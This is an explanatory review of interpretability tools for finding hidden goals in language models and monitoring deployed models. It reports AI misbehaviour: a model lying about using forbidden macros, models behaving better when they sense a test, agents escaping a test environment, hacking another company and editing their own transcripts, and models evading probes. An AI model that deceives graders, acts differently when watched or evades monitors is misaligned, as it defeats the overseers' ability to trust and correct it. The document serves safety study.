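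The researchers applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased graders, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. In other safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the situation as a test. Suppressing the directions for those words sometimes led to malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before, so in those cases an overseer who had watched only the original behaviour would have been falsely reassured.

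A word such as "trick" is only a clue to a goal. The lens can only show concepts that a single vocabulary entry can express. Natural language autoencoders avoid this limit by translating activity into sentences. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how the model computes them. The lens may also work poorly on some models, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much older and smaller one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. Their version groups similar activity, computes a separate matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

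### Unlabelled and unplanted goals

The main objection to probes is that they find only what their trainers thought to label. A probe for false statements would miss an assistant that favours one brand while saying only true things about it. The Jacobian lens partly avoids this problem because it can return any token in the vocabulary. Comparing SAE features before and after training also helps. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search using only the fine-tuning data, without any questions designed to reveal misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation rose most. Someone reading those 100 labels might well have noticed them, but would still have needed to work out which features affected behaviour.

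Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals a model learns on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activity, and goals that develop over a long training process could be more diffuse. The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models in AuditBench and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

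Al Zami and colleagues describe work by Cooney and others, who found that models trained to lie often do not believe what they are supposed to be denying. Their planted lies may therefore not be lies in the relevant sense, and a probe for conflict between belief and statement would have nothing to detect. Cooney and others then built models that verifiably held the belief. Activation-based detectors did much worse on these models, while a language model that read their written reasoning still did well. This supports the objection and suggests that an overseer may sometimes learn more from what a model writes than from its activity.

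Some of the evidence comes from goals that nobody planted. In a maze network that came to prefer the corner without being trained to, researchers found the channels for the intended target but not for the unintended one. GPT-4o was not trained to recommend bank robbery either, but researchers found features that predicted and controlled this unintended behaviour after a short period of training had made it conspicuous. A goal that formed gradually and rarely affected behaviour would be harder to find, and researchers would have no known answer to check their findings against.

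## Investigations and monitoring of deployed models

When a company examines a new model before release, the investigators can only check whether different kinds of evidence agree. Nobody has planted a goal for them to find, so they have no known answer to compare their findings with. They also often start without a precise question. If a model answers an English message in Russian, for example, it isn't obvious what a probe should look for.

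### Turning a layer's activity into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a tool for this early stage of an investigation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a layer's activity at one position in a text and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training minimises

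loss = average of [sum over units of (original − rebuilt)²]

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring the rebuilt activity closer to the original. The verbaliser tries out different descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to a small reconstruction error.

The researchers report the result as a share of the variation in the layer's activity:

score = 1 − loss ÷ (average squared distance of the activity from its mean)

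The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the average activity and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions lose 20% to 40% of the variation. The lost part could be important, since the Jacobian lens experiments showed that a small share of the activity can control the model's answers.

The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being clear or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They later tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information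 seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An NLA is a population-level method because the verbaliser reads the whole layer's activity at once, without labelling any unit or learned feature. It doesn't need labelled examples, as a probe does, and it isn't limited to an SAE's list of features or to single vocabulary entries. It might also pick up information that no weighted sum of the units can extract. However, nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given sentence.

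### Why a readable description may be wrong

One NLA description of activity from a rhyme about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the rhyme. Such inventions are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with their source passages and found that the descriptions got broad themes right more often than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the rebuilding score improved.

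True statements are more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring positions in the text, and deleting them from a description usually harms the reconstruction more. The effect of deletion is too noisy to settle individual cases, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to single statements.

These checks cover only statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. There is no similar way to check statements about what the model was planning or suspected. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could use a few real clues in the activity to infer a plausible story that the activity doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

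Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. Researchers can check the output of this newer method by running the original model on the texts and measuring the activation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the texts reproduced new activity better than an NLA did, and they activated 89 percent of the SAE features that Feng had kept out of training. But someone still has to work out what the texts have in common, which is also a weakness of labelling neurons from their strongest examples.

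### Cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language the model eventually used, starting long before the switch, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

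This suggested that the model persistently represented the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing published case because the descriptions led to a specific prediction about the training data, which anyone with access to that data could check without relying on the model.

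In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA descriptions, it had already worked out 491 and relied on its own answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92.

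The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports their account of where the number came from but provides much less evidence about intent. A report of 491 would look the same whether the model was hiding the tool's result or trusted its own arithmetic.

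The researchers could also test a description by editing it. They rebuilt the activity from both the original and the edited text, then added the difference to the model's activity. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and random changes of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward, and not just which words it favoured. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

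The experiment followed up a more worrying finding by Anthropic in a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, that model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions mentioned misleading the grader, but the model's written output did not.

These cases involve real models and behaviour that nobody planted, which makes them more realistic than most controlled tests. They are also a handful of successes that a company selected from its own investigations, so they show that NLAs can provide correct leads but not how often the leads are wrong.

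### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, so it could have attempted blackmail. It declined. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

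Since nobody can observe what the model really took the situation to be, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA readings changed when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if the description of any one of them referred to a test. The readings passed three checks:

- They were more common in tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent for a standard coding benchmark, and under 1 percent for ordinary conversations.
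- They rose when the researchers steered the model's activity towards awareness of testing, and fell when they steered it away.
- They fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

In seven of the 16 tests, more than 5 percent of responses counted as aware even though the model never mentioned a test in writing. These percentages are not probabilities that the model believed it was in a test. With 50 tokens checked per response, a false alarm on one token in a thousand would flag about 5 percent of responses, so comparing the rates with those in ordinary use is more informative than any single figure. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less than the model revealed in writing, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long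 response.

An earlier case suggests that this awareness can affect behaviour. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80 its output included a suspicion that it was being tested. When the researchers steered its activity away from directions linked to that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases, though the rate was 5 percent or less in most versions of the experiment. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

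Researchers disagree about what this reveals about the model's motives. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles. Both explanations fit the results, because steering showed that the representation of being tested affected behaviour but did not show what the model was trying to achieve, which matters more to someone overseeing its goals.

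### The automated auditing benchmark

To measure how often NLAs lead to the right answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same planted goal that Marks and colleagues had used, which was to exploit the biases of automated graders. An AI agent succeeded if it discovered that this goal was the common cause of the model's odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

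Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not their cause. This is evidence that a population-level method can reveal a goal that labelled features miss, although most attempts still failed. When agents could search only the early training data, which included documents describing the biases, they often found the answer almost immediately, and an NLA didn't help.

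An NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned grader biases in its descriptions, while one that read a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but not their common cause. In this model, at least, the more general content was readable in the middle layers but missing from later readings. The NLA that the researchers evaluated on Opus 4.6 also read a layer two thirds of the way through, so it may have missed such content.

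The successful descriptions may have come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activity it was given. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the planted biases. Given activity about chocolate in a recipe, it might have produced the explanation even if the activity didn't contain it. Such a description would still help an auditor find the cause, but it would not record what the model was representing at that moment.

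### Monitors in use

NLAs are more practical for investigating a few suspicious transcripts than for monitoring a model continuously. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every position, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Probes and SAEs need much less compute. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that it built probes to detect models cheating on their tasks in real time.

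Anthropic has moved towards this kind of work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had mainly aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how those components produce behaviour. Doing this completely has proved difficult, and translating a model's activity into text has proved easier. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on tools that do this translation. The team doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defence, which is unsurprising because the translations can contain invented details.

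Lindsey cites the decline of written reasoning as one reason for urgency. A monitor that reads what a model writes can't catch reasoning the model never writes down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites the growing number of incidents that need explaining, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems.

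OpenAI has described a monitor that reads its models' written reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its report on the incident, quoted by Henry, OpenAI states that the monitor wasn't running at the time and estimates that it would otherwise have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

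The incident also shows why a second source of evidence would be useful. METR, which evaluates AI models and investigated the break-in, found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity doesn't depend on what the agents leave in the transcript. But nobody appears to have examined the main model's activity during the incident, so we don't know whether an internal monitor would have worked. Henry adds that researchers have trained models to evade a probe completely, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

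### The dispute over the right scale

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year before Anthropic's announcement. Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, and that they would now work directly on safety problems and measure progress on them. Their experience with SAEs was one reason. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt a layer's activity, without knowing what the remaining error meant or how small it had to be. They learned more from practical tests, such as comparing SAE features with ordinary probes. An NLA's score is hard to interpret for the same reason, since nobody knows what is in the 20 to 40 percent that the descriptions lose.

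Some critics think interpretability researchers were wrong to aim for a full account of a model's inner workings. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of building something like a highly accurate MRI scanner that would fully reveal those workings. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) replied the next month that models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. It argues that a model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. It also cites a study in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The article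 recommends starting with patterns of activity across many units, an approach its writers have used in their own research.

Length is a strong objection to explaining a model completely, but a much weaker one to explaining a single behaviour, such as the neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement. The objection about unusual cases also applies to population-level methods, since a direction for deception is an even shorter summary than a circuit, and probes for deception often missed unfamiliar kinds of lie.

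The critics also argue that individual components can't be very informative, because models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. But ablation experiments show that the remaining components can compensate for the removed ones, which weakens this argument.

Those who still want a full account worry about how the field now measures success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that need fewer resources on immediate tasks, only work that wins those comparisons will survive, whether or not it leads to understanding. It criticises NLAs because nobody can trace a description to its source in the activity, and because the verbaliser can invent the reasoning that an overseer wants to monitor. One commenter on DeepMind's post added that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories. Others replied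 that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that the more ambitious programme will succeed, and they don't think it should stop. However, the interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers its most ambitious version probably dead.

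Goodfire's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as summarised by Henry, challenges that pessimism most directly by arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, individual neurons are much more legible than the early work on GPT-2 XL suggested, and an account built from them becomes more plausible. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher and former OpenAI employee, while the two companies discussed a possible acquisition or partnership.

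The evidence is still preliminary. Goodfire says that its figures come from early audits and that its one diagram of a trillion-parameter model shows a hand-picked part. Researchers might also understand most neurons and still miss the few that matter for a rare goal. Both models named in the essay have public weights, so other researchers can repeat the audits. However, the larger one, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would be expensive to examine.
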